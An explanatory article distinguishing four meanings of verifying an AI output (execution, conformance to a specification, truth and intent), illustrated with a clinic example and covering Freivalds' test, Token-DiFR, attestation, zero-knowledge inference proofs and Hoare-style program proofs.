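# Four meanings of "verifying" an AI output

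## What it means to check an AI system's output

An AI system responds to a request with an output, such as a text, a program, a proof or a number. The requester, meaning the person or organisation that made the request, often wants the output checked before relying on it. The checker may be a person, an ordinary computer program or another AI model. People commonly call an output that passes "verified", which can mean that a computer carried out the stated computation correctly, that the output meets a specification written in a formal language, that the output's claims about the world are true, or that the output serves the requester's purpose. An output can pass a check in one of these four senses and fail in another.

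In all four kinds of check, a checker compares an output with a standard and uses evidence to reach a verdict. The standard is what the output has to match. The evidence is what the checker looks at to decide whether it does, such as test results, a proof, a second calculation or a phone call. Someone who calls a report "verified" makes a definite claim only if they name the standard, and others can weigh that claim only if they also know the evidence.

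The standard an output is checked against and the evidence that it meets that standard can vary independently. In *Intent Formalization*, a Microsoft Research article on AI-written code, Lahiri (2026) separates the specification (what the code should do) from confirming that the code does it, and describes three kinds of evidence that can be used for the same specification. Testing runs the program on a finite number of inputs. Runtime checks compare the program's behaviour with the specification every time the program runs in actual use, so they catch a violation only when one happens. A proof covers all possible inputs. Two programmers can both honestly report that their code is "verified against the specification" when one ran ten tests and the other has a proof.

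### One output and four questions

Suppose a clinic wants to phone patients who are overdue for a yearly check-up. It asks an AI service for help, and the service returns a program that lists every record whose last visit is more than 365 days old, along with the sentence "41 patients are overdue." The clinic's manager could ask four different questions about this output before the receptionist starts calling.

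| Check | Question about the clinic's output | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Execution check | Did the number 41 come from running this program, without error, on the clinic's records? | The stated computation on the stated input |
| Conformance check | Does the program list every record whose last visit is more than 365 days old, and no other record? | A specification in a formal language |
| Truth check | Are 41 patients in fact overdue? | How things stand in the world |
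| Intent check | Does this output do what the clinic wanted it for? | The requester's purpose |

The execution check is about a single event: one run, on one day, over one file. The conformance check is about the program, including runs that nobody has started yet. It needs a specification, meaning a precise statement of what the output must satisfy, in a form that a machine can test or prove. The clinic's is short. For every record in the file, the record is on the list if and only if today's date minus the date of its last visit comes to more than 365 days. (Even this leaves something to decide, since a record with no visits has no date to subtract.)

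The truth check applies to the sentence, which is about patients, whereas the specification is about records. The intent check covers the whole output, and only the clinic can decide what that output must be compared with.

The evidence differs as well. If the manager reruns the program on the same file and gets 41 again, that is good evidence about execution but almost none about whether those people are overdue. Asking a few of the patients when they last had a check-up helps test whether the sentence is true, but it is a poor way to find out whether the program will handle next month's file.

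### False acceptance and false rejection

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes an output that lacks the property being checked for, and a false rejection when it fails an output that has it. Pezzè and Young (2008), in a software testing textbook chapter titled *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, call a checking technique "optimistic" if it may accept programs that lack the property and "pessimistic" if it may reject programs that have it. Testing is their classic optimistic technique, because no finite number of tests can guarantee that a program is correct. Many automatic analyses of program behaviour are pessimistic. Some tools can also return "don't know", and whether this leads to false acceptances or false rejections depends on whether the user treats it as a pass or a failure.

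No automatic technique avoids both errors in general. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Pezzè and Young explain that a perfect automatic check of almost any interesting property of program behaviour would also solve Turing's problem. Every automatic technique for checking such a property therefore fails on at least one program, and they write that failure is common in practice.

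Pezzè and Young argue that a careful checker should not always choose the pessimistic side, even though refusing a good program may seem less harmful than passing a bad one. A tool that never passes a faulty program often produces a very long list of warnings, most of them false alarms. A person can pick out the real faults from among a few false alarms but not from among hundreds, and so may miss the very faults the tool was meant to catch.

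The usual technical vocabulary for these errors can mislead readers because different texts use "sound" for opposite guarantees. Pezzè and Young call an analysis "sound" if it reports that a program satisfies a formula only when the program does, so when the formula expresses correctness, soundness rules out false acceptance. Lahiri applies the word to specifications that do not reject valid programs, so soundness in that sense rules out false rejection.

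Both kinds of error are defined relative to the property being checked. Suppose a conformance checker passes the clinic's program, and the program does list exactly the records that fit the 365-day rule. The pass is correct, even if the list turns out to be useless to the receptionist. The mistake would be to treat a pass on conformance as a pass on intent.

### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

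Producing an output and checking it are separate tasks, and different people often do the work. The AI service may write the clinic's program in seconds, but the time needed to check it depends first on the standard. Rerunning the program on a file takes a moment, while finding out when 41 people last saw a doctor could take the receptionist an afternoon. The familiar claim that checking is easier than producing is therefore too vague to assess until someone specifies the check.

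The work needed to check an output also depends on how much error the checker will accept. Pezzè and Young give the example of a one-line Java function that adds two 32-bit integers. Establishing its correctness by trying every pair of inputs would take 2^64 tests, or about 1.8 × 10^19, which is roughly 585 years at a billion tests a second. (The textbook's figure of 30,000 years is an arithmetic error.) A tester who tries only a thousand pairs finishes immediately but accepts some risk of passing a faulty function.

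Lahiri argues that AI has upset the old balance between the two jobs. AI systems now write code faster than people can review it, and the share of code that anyone examines carefully is shrinking. The code also looks right because it compiles and often passes a few tests, which makes its errors harder to spot than those in human-written code.

When a property is too hard to check, a checker can check an easier one instead. One of Pezzè and Young's examples is the rule that a program must give each variable a value before using it. A C compiler cannot always determine whether a program obeys this rule, because the answer depends on which paths through the program can ever run. The designers of Java adopted a stricter rule that a compiler can check precisely. It requires the program to set the variable on every path, including paths that can never run. Every program that passes also obeys the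 original rule, but Java rejects some harmless programs.

In other cases a machine can do only part of the checking. Pezzè and Young consider a requirements document in which every significant technical term must have a glossary entry. Deciding which terms are significant takes human judgement, but looking up each one is tedious work that people do badly. They propose that people mark the significant terms with a special text style and that a program confirm that every marked term has an entry. The program does this exactly, but it doesn't detect significant terms that people failed to mark or check whether the glossary's definitions are any good.

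The clinic's program makes the same kind of substitution. It replaces "overdue for a yearly check-up" with "last visit more than 365 days ago", which a computer can check by subtracting one date from another. Java's rule is safe because meeting it guarantees that the original condition is met too. Nobody has yet given the clinic a reason to think this is true of its own rule.

### Verification and validation

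Decades before AI systems could write programs, software engineers found that a program could be well made without being useful. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, described an order-processing project whose programmers structured their code beautifully but put too little effort into working out what the whole system should be. The system was less efficient, more prone to error and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced.

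Barry Boehm, then at the American technology company TRW, later gave engineers two questions to distinguish verification from validation. Verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* traces the questions to an article Boehm published in 1984. They are clearer than the article's formal definitions, which UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduce. Under those definitions, verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements from the phase before, and validation evaluates whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Read literally, both definitions compare software with a document, and only the question about the right product allows for the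 document itself being wrong.

Standards bodies have since included the user in the definition. Electropedia's *verification*, an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, part of an online handbook of systems engineering, reports the definition of validation in ISO 9000:2015, a quality-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is nearly the same sentence, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 text in May 2026 and modified some of its definitions.

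The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, the engineering association IEEE's standard on the subject, defines verification much as Boehm did, as deciding whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* also quotes this edition. It defines validation as providing evidence that the software satisfies the system requirements allocated to it, solves the right problem, and meets its intended use and its users' needs. This list is slightly untidy because satisfying allocated requirements is about conformance, while the rest is about purpose. The current edition, from IEEE (2025), still pairs conformity to requirements with intended use and user needs.

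Pezzè and Young distinguish verification from validation most sharply. In their account, verification compares two descriptions with each other, while validation compares a description with somebody's actual needs. The same document can be the specification in one check and the implementation in another. The clinic's 365-day rule is the specification when someone checks the program against it, but it is what's being checked when someone asks whether it fairly represents "overdue for a yearly check-up". A good specification is precise enough that people cannot disagree about whether a given behaviour meets it. Needs are not that precise, so validation always involves human judgement.

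Even in a small task, a program can meet its specification without doing what the user meant. In an example from Lahiri, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Each reading has an exact specification, and the program may conform to the one the user did not mean. Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct.

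The engineers' terms separate conformance (verification) from intent (validation), but they have no separate place for execution. The definitions deal with products, such as designs, components and finished systems. The clinic has a program, but it also has the number 41, which supposedly came from a particular run that the clinic did not see. The program could pass verification and validation even if the number came from an old copy of the records, or from no run at all. The clinic could add a requirement that "the service shall run the program on today's records", and verification would then cover the run, because "specified requirements" can include almost anything. But the word "verified" would then no longer distinguish a correct program from a correct run. The electrotechnical vocabulary does mention "performing alternative calculations", which is a natural way to check a run, but only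 as one kind of evidence that requirements are met. The lack of a separate term for checking execution probably did little harm while most buyers of software ran it themselves on their own machines.

These engineers did not treat truth separately either, because most of the products they had in mind were programs, which contain no assertions about the world. AI outputs contain many. Someone could require every statement in an output to be true, but that requirement would resemble one that Boehm quoted from a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." Hosier complained that nobody can demonstrate conformance to a specification in such terms. A requirement of truth likewise gives the checker no procedure, so the checker would still have to work out how to find the facts about the patients, and then find them.

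ISO defines verification in a way that covers truth in a different standard, *Conformity assessment* (2019), which sets rules for organisations that examine other people's claims. There, verification means confirming that a claim is truthfully stated, and validation means confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. ISS's *verification*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute, adds that verification in this sense applies to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. "41 patients are overdue" is such a claim. A verifier following the conformity-assessment standard would therefore have to find out whether it is correct, while one following the electrotechnical vocabulary would only need to check the output against the written requirements. In arms control, verification means confirming that another party is keeping to an agreement. *Prioritizing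 Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) describes a similar task for AI systems that someone other than the verifier controls.

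## Confirming that a computation was carried out correctly

An execution check confirms that an output y came from running a stated program or model f on a stated input x with stated settings. The clinic can do this by rerunning its program f on the file of records x and checking whether y is again 41. A customer of an AI service usually sees only the reply and has neither the model nor the machines to run it.

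Such customers do not always get the model they asked for. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-2024 audit of 31 endpoints (points of access to a model) at nine commercial providers of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints produced outputs with a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights. Bugs can have the same effect as substituting another model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at the AI company Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely next words, so that some English prompts drew replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

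The claim being checked covers the computation's settings, which Karvonen and colleagues say include the model's weights, its numerical precision, the rules for choosing words and the seed of the random number generator. A provider that advertises 16-bit weights but stores them in 4 bits is running a different function f under the same name.

### Three computations behind one reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To extend a text, it runs a forward pass, which uses the text so far and the model's weights (billions of numbers fixed in training) to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step then picks one token, usually with some randomness. The service appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Someone who says "the computation was correct" may mean the forward pass, the sampling, or the arithmetic or reasoning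 written in the text.

Suppose a reply contains the line "17 × 23 = 401", when the correct product is 391. Every multiplication in the forward pass may have been exact, and the sampler may have followed its rule, so a check on either would pass. Recalculating 17 × 23 would reveal the mistake.

The clinic could check the wrong computation. If a language model wrote "41 patients are overdue" without running the program, checking the model's forward pass and sampling would confirm only that the model wrote that sentence. The clinic wanted to know whether the program gives 41, so the f in its check has to be the program.

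### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Most of the work in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes much less computation than producing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the following method in 1977. Given two n × n matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the checker generates a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two always agree.

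A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product C has 51 instead of 50. If the coins give r = (1, 0), then A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), and the wrong product passes. If they give r = (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker catches the error. Of the four possible vectors, the two with a 1 in the second place catch it.

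A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in row j and column k. With every other coin flip held fixed, changing r's k-th coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dr by that nonzero amount, so the entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this argument to a product that a language model reports, provided that all three matrices are fixed before the checker draws r and that each round uses a fresh r. After twenty rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 1,048,576. In exact arithmetic, a correct product is never rejected.

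For n = 1,000, recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ = 10⁹ multiplications. Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, at 10⁶ multiplications each, so twenty rounds take 6 × 10⁷, about a seventeenth as many. (The true figure is lower, since multiplying by a vector of zeros and ones needs only additions.) The advantage grows with the size of the matrices. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed ten rounds on three kinds of chip and found that the time they took, as a share of the time for the matrix multiplication, fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The share was higher for the 16-bit numbers common in AI work, because modern chips multiply large 16-bit matrices so fast.

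A checker can also make each round more likely to catch an error. When the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and the entries of r are drawn from all p values, a wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/p, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating a model's matrix arithmetic. For a prime near 2³¹, that bound is about one in two billion.

The same paper points out that the test saves no computation when B is a single vector, because checking the product then takes as much computation as calculating it. A model that writes one token at a time does mostly this kind of multiplication. A checker who waits for the finished reply can combine the vectors for all its positions into large matrices, so the test saves computation again.

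Other obstacles are harder to remove. The checker needs the matrices themselves, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a cryptographic fingerprint of secret weights is no substitute for them. Ordinary models also work with rounded numbers, so A(Br) and Cr will differ slightly even for an honestly computed product. The checker therefore has to allow some tolerance, and the bound of 1/2 does not apply to errors within that tolerance. Finally, a forward pass contains steps that are not matrix products. Slalom, an early system that Zhou and colleagues describe, splits the work accordingly. A protected part of the processor sends the matrix products to a faster, untrusted chip and checks the results with Freivalds' test.

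### Running the model again

A checker with the weights could repeat the whole run and compare the texts, but this works badly because of how computers round. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In the first case, the computer loses the 0.1 before it subtracts. A forward pass contains a huge number of sums, so changing the order of addition shifts the scores a little.

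Services constantly change that order because they process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its sums. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which identified varying server load as the main reason that identical requests get different replies. Its researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on the model Qwen3-235B with randomness switched off, so that the model always took the top-scoring token, and got 80 distinct outputs. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the scores can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then builds on different text.

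A checker who required identical text would therefore reject a lot of honest work. The same researchers showed that special routines can keep the order of addition fixed, so that runs on the same hardware and software match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because providers use different chips and software, and they expect that checkers will still need a statistical test. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions another use for reproducible runs, in which several providers do the same job and a referee resolves any disagreement. This works as long as at least one provider is honest.

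### Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR

Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, tolerates small differences in the scores but holds the random numbers fixed. It relies on how common software samples tokens. For each token i in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number g(i), multiplies it by a setting T called the temperature, adds the result to the token's score ℓ(i), and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed can regenerate them.

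1. The provider writes a reply using a seed that the checker knows.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished reply through its own trusted copy of the model. It does this in a single pass over all positions, which often runs at three to five times the speed of writing.
3. At each position the checker regenerates the random numbers and finds the token v that its own copy would have picked.
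4. It compares v with the provider's token u by computing δ = (ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(u) + T·g(u)).
5. It caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens, and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose instead that the checker's copy gives "late" a total of 7.31 and "overdue" 7.29, and the provider's reply has "overdue". Rounding can produce that gap of 0.02. If the reply instead had a token with a total of 4.10, the gap would be 3.21, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

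A model at ordinary settings could give a vast number of replies to one prompt, so without the seed, showing that a reply is plausible for that model rules out very little. When the seed was known, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. They compared honest runs on various hardware with runs containing a deliberate fault. They measured detection by AUC, restricted to false-rejection rates of at most 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Detection of weights cut to 4 bits reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler fault, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average could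 not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0 when the honest baseline mixed different kinds of hardware, but it could when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider.

One honest run used a different software library, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B its gaps were as large as those from the 8-bit memory fault. Karvonen and colleagues left this run out of their main baseline and write that users must decide whether to accept such a difference as noise. Until someone decides how far an implementation may differ from f and still count as f, nobody can say whether y came from f.

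A pass on a single reply is also weak evidence, since a model with a minor fault still produced the expected token more than 95% of the time. Token-DiFR tests batches of several thousand tokens as a whole. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public. The audit of 31 endpoints also required the weights, but it needed no cooperation from the providers, not even a shared seed. It compared samples from each service with samples from the reference weights. With ten samples per prompt on average, its median chance of detecting the distortions it was tested on was 77.4%. The result describes an endpoint's general behaviour and cannot show that any one reply was computed correctly.

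Activation-DiFR, the companion method, needs far fewer tokens because the provider sends more information. During a forward pass, the model computes activations, a list of 4,096 or more intermediate numbers for each token. The provider multiplies this list, a, by a random matrix P to compress it into a short fingerprint, Pa. The checker computes its own activations, â, for the same text, compresses them with the same matrix, and measures the distance between Pa and Pâ. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so a real difference in the activations remains detectable after compression. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and the fingerprints took 25 to 75% less data than those of earlier methods.

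However, the fingerprint does not check sampling. It shows that the activations match the text, which they would do whether or not the model chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues call this evidence of "reconstructability" as opposed to "generation authenticity". Where the stakes are high, they recommend combining the two methods, using the fingerprint to check the forward pass closely and the other method to check the choice of tokens.

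### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed mode and issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of what they loaded. The customer can check the signature without having the model's weights or repeating the computation. Zhou and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Hopper chips this mode adds less than 7% overhead to most language model queries, and almost none for large models and long texts.

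An attestation is the most direct evidence of where an output came from, because it concerns the run itself. Its reliability depends on the hardware. The customer has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to extract information from sealed processors. The provider must also agree to switch the mode on and let customers check the attestations. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 50 defences, and customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware ones without the provider's help.

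### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that its model produced a reply. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it cannot later match to different weights. With each reply it sends a proof, which the customer checks against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. A proof that reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof. Each proof covers one run on one input, unlike a proof that a program meets its specification on every input.

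To build the proof, the provider rewrites the model as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. A matrix product becomes a set of sums, and functions that are awkward to write as equations become lookups in a table of permitted input and output pairs. The provider must then convince the customer that many sums are right without making the customer compute them.

The usual tool for this is the sumcheck protocol, which *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula et al., 2026) describes in detail. Like Freivalds' test, it replaces a long comparison with a random one that is likely to catch an error. Suppose the provider claims that a polynomial h with m variables adds up to H over all 2ᵐ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The provider sends the customer a polynomial q in one variable, which should equal the same sum with the first variable left open. The customer confirms that q(0) + q(1)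 = H, picks a random number s, and asks the provider to show that the sum with the first variable set to s equals q(s). Each round removes one variable, so after m rounds the customer only needs the value of h at one random point to finish the check. If H is wrong, the provider has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the customer's checks. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at so few points that a random s almost always exposes the error.

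The customer has little work to do because the provider does much more. Sanjaya and colleagues tested the system for proving language model outputs that Qu, Sun and colleagues present in *zkGPT*. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the system took 147.7 seconds to prove a run of the small model GPT-2 over 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds needed to generate the response. Sanjaya and colleagues cut the proving time by a factor of up to 6.84 by splitting the proof into parts and working on them in parallel.

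In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models, but by November they had become feasible. Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reported proving 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents.

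| System | Model | Proving time per token | Compared with running the model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 2.3 s | about 1,560 times | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | not given | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 s | 41 to 50 times | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 0.009 s | 72 to 94 times | Help Net Security |

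The table shows a fairly clear trend, but it doesn't rank the systems, because the machines differ and so does what each proof covers. Xia and colleagues explain why a large overhead remains. AI chips are built for low-precision multiplication, but proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the run, and the provider has to commit to all of them. For big models, these values don't fit in the chip's memory, and moving them back and forth takes time.

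A customer without the weights can check a FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. At the speeds behind the table, a chip of the kind Anthropic used would do plain prompt processing on 1,024 tokens in well under a second, so a checker who already had the weights and enough such chips would finish sooner by recomputing.

Exact arithmetic also reduces model quality. A proof needs a model that works in whole numbers, with every rounding decision fixed in advance. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard exam and mathematics benchmarks.

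The proof applies only if the provider serves the whole-number version of the model. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies written by ordinary floating-point software matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts to prove replies from ordinary software with random sampling, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

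The proofs also differ in what they cover. By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the top-scoring continuation of a given text. An optional mode covers every token of a reply but accepts some that were not the top choice. Neither mode checks random sampling, and Solberg notes that a reply cut short still passes as a complete one. Solberg's system covers every token, the decision to stop, and sampling from a seed that the server did not choose. As in Token-DiFR, the seed has to be fixed, because otherwise the proof would show only that some seed leads to this reply. However, Solberg's proofs are larger and do not hide the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

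A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to show that FlashProve's protocol has only a negligible probability of accepting a false statement. However, according to Help Net Security, the company warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly.

### An output that a model could have produced

A program can run correctly and still give a false answer. Suppose one of the clinic's patients had her check-up last month, but nobody entered it in the file. The program counts her as overdue and returns 41. That is the correct output for that file, so an execution check should pass it.

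A right answer can likewise come from the wrong model. Suppose a customer pays for a large model, the provider secretly uses a small one, and both would answer "391" when asked for 17 × 23. The output should fail an execution check, by definition, because the large model did not produce it. Token-DiFR would pass it, since every token matches what the large model would have produced. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and regard such a sample as effectively legitimate.

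That is reasonable for a customer who wanted the product of two numbers. But an auditor who wants to know which model the provider runs has learned almost nothing, and needs enough text for the two models' outputs to differ. Some services also charge for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, and a matching answer is no evidence of how many the model wrote. Zhou and colleagues therefore define "service integrity" to require a correct bill as well as the contracted model.

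Cryptographic proofs narrow the gap between showing that a model could have produced a reply and showing that it did, but they don't close it. Once the weights, prompt, settings and seed are fixed, a model that uses only whole numbers has only one possible reply, and the provider has to work through the entire computation to prove it. But the proof establishes only a relation between numbers, and doesn't show when or where the computation took place. *Seal, Then Sample* says of its own method that even when the provider proves every part of the model, the result does not prove how much physical computation took place. For evidence about the physical computation, a customer needs something like an attestation, which requires trusting a chip.

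A valid proof may also establish less than the customer supposes. It can show that some weights matching a given commitment yield y on input x, but the customer wants to know that the weights of a particular model do. That requires knowing that the commitment belongs to that model, which the proof cannot establish. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) therefore has the checker compare the commitment with the model's announced identity as a separate step. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment from the published file, as Solberg's system allows, but if they are secret, the customer depends on the provider or an auditor to say which model the commitment stands for. Even then, the proofs establish that replies checked against the same commitment come from the same weights. That may be enough for an outside evaluator that tested a model under one commitment and wants to know whether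 the public is getting the same model.

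## Confirming that an output meets a formal specification

An execution check can confirm that a computer ran the clinic's program without error, but it won't detect a fault in the program itself, such as comparing dates the wrong way round. A conformance check looks for such faults, and in its strongest form it covers every input the specification permits.

### Preconditions, postconditions and triples

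A program's specification usually consists of a condition on the inputs, called the precondition, and a condition that the result must meet, called the postcondition. The clinic's 365-day rule is a postcondition, and the precondition could be that every record has a date of last visit. This precondition excludes patients who have never visited, so the program can crash on their records and still meet the specification.

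Computer scientists write the whole claim as a triple, {P} C {Q}: if the precondition P is true before the program C starts, the postcondition Q is true when C finishes. The notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, put the braces around the program instead. His example divides x by y using only subtraction:

1. Set the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0.
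2. As long as y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q.

With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. Hoare proves this for all non-negative whole numbers using a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. The invariant here is x = r + y × q. At the start r is x and q is 0, so the equation holds. Each pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, and since (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q, the equation still holds. The loop stops only when r < y, which gives the rest of the postcondition. Hoare's formal version of this proof takes twelve lines.

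The proof also covers y = 0, where the program runs forever because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged. Hoare's triple describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a program that never stops satisfies any postcondition. This guarantee is called partial correctness, and total correctness also requires that the program stop. With the precondition y > 0, the division program is totally correct, because r shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below 0.

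Work on AI-written code often requires total correctness. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as producing a program and a certificate from which a checker can establish that the program stops on every input satisfying the precondition and returns an output satisfying the postcondition.

The form of the certificate depends on the language. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, the programmer writes preconditions after "requires" and postconditions after "ensures", then adds loop invariants and other hints. An automatic solver then tries to complete the proof. Verus works in much the same way for Rust programs. In the proof assistant Lean, the author must write the proof explicitly, though Lean can automate some steps.

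### Tests, runtime checks and proofs

Tests, runtime checks and proofs can all use the same specification, but they cover different runs of the program.

| Evidence | What it covers | When a fault comes to light | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The inputs that someone tried | Before use, if a test input triggers it | Expected results, or a postcondition that a computer can evaluate |
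| Runtime checks | Every run that takes place | During the run that goes wrong | A postcondition that a computer can evaluate, and time to evaluate it on each run |
| Proof | Every input that the precondition permits | Before use, when the proof attempt fails | A specification in logic, and a proof |

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dafny with a program that shows the difference. The program adds the whole numbers from 0 to n, and its postcondition is that the sum s equals n(n + 1)/2. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so the program is correct for every n from 0 upwards. Suppose someone rewrites it in a language whose integers stop at 2,147,483,647, a common limit. The sum for n = 65,535 is 2,147,450,880, which fits, but the sum for n = 65,536 does not.

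A tester who tries every n up to 60,000 finds no fault. A runtime check catches the fault the first time a user enters 65,536 or more, if the check itself can handle larger numbers. Someone attempting a proof gets stuck at the addition, because they have to show that the result always fits. They can finish the proof only by changing the program or adding n ≤ 65,535 to the precondition.

Some postconditions cannot be used in a test or a runtime check. A condition about all whole numbers is easy to write in logic, but a computer cannot evaluate it by trying every number. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each postcondition with a version that a computer can run. For 35.5% of the paper's 3,037 programming problems, Lean could derive the runnable version from the original. For the rest, a language model wrote the runnable version, and the researchers then proved that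 it agreed with the original on all valid inputs.

Postconditions that a computer can evaluate are useful even without proofs. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

Proofs usually take the most work, and the amount depends on how the program is written. Li and colleagues compare two correct programs that find the largest number in a list. One follows the structure of the list, and its proof follows the postcondition case by case. The other is shorter and carries a running maximum through the list, so its proof needs an extra, more general statement about every possible starting value. A system that writes the shorter program but never finds the extra statement will fail to verify a correct program, which is a false rejection.

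A failed proof attempt is weak evidence that a program is wrong, but a refutation, which is a proof that the program does not meet its specification, is conclusive. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that looks for both proofs and refutations. On 600 statements from existing verification projects, it found 588 proofs and nine refutations, leaving three statements unresolved.

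### Sorting a list

Suppose a requester wants a program that sorts a list L of whole numbers and returns the result M. Every list has a sorted version, so the specification needs no precondition. An obvious postcondition is that M is in increasing order, meaning that M[i] ≤ M[j] for any two positions i < j.

A program that ignores L and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of elements that could be out of order. The proof is trivial and correct, so a checker should accept it. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also meets the specification.

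The specification lacks a clause requiring every number to occur in the result M as many times as it occurs in the input L. With this clause added, the empty-list program fails on L = 3, 1, 2, because 3 occurs once in L but never in an empty list. No sound checker will then accept a proof that the program meets the specification, but a tester who tried only an empty L would still pass it, because an empty list is the right result for that input. If the clause required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and pass.

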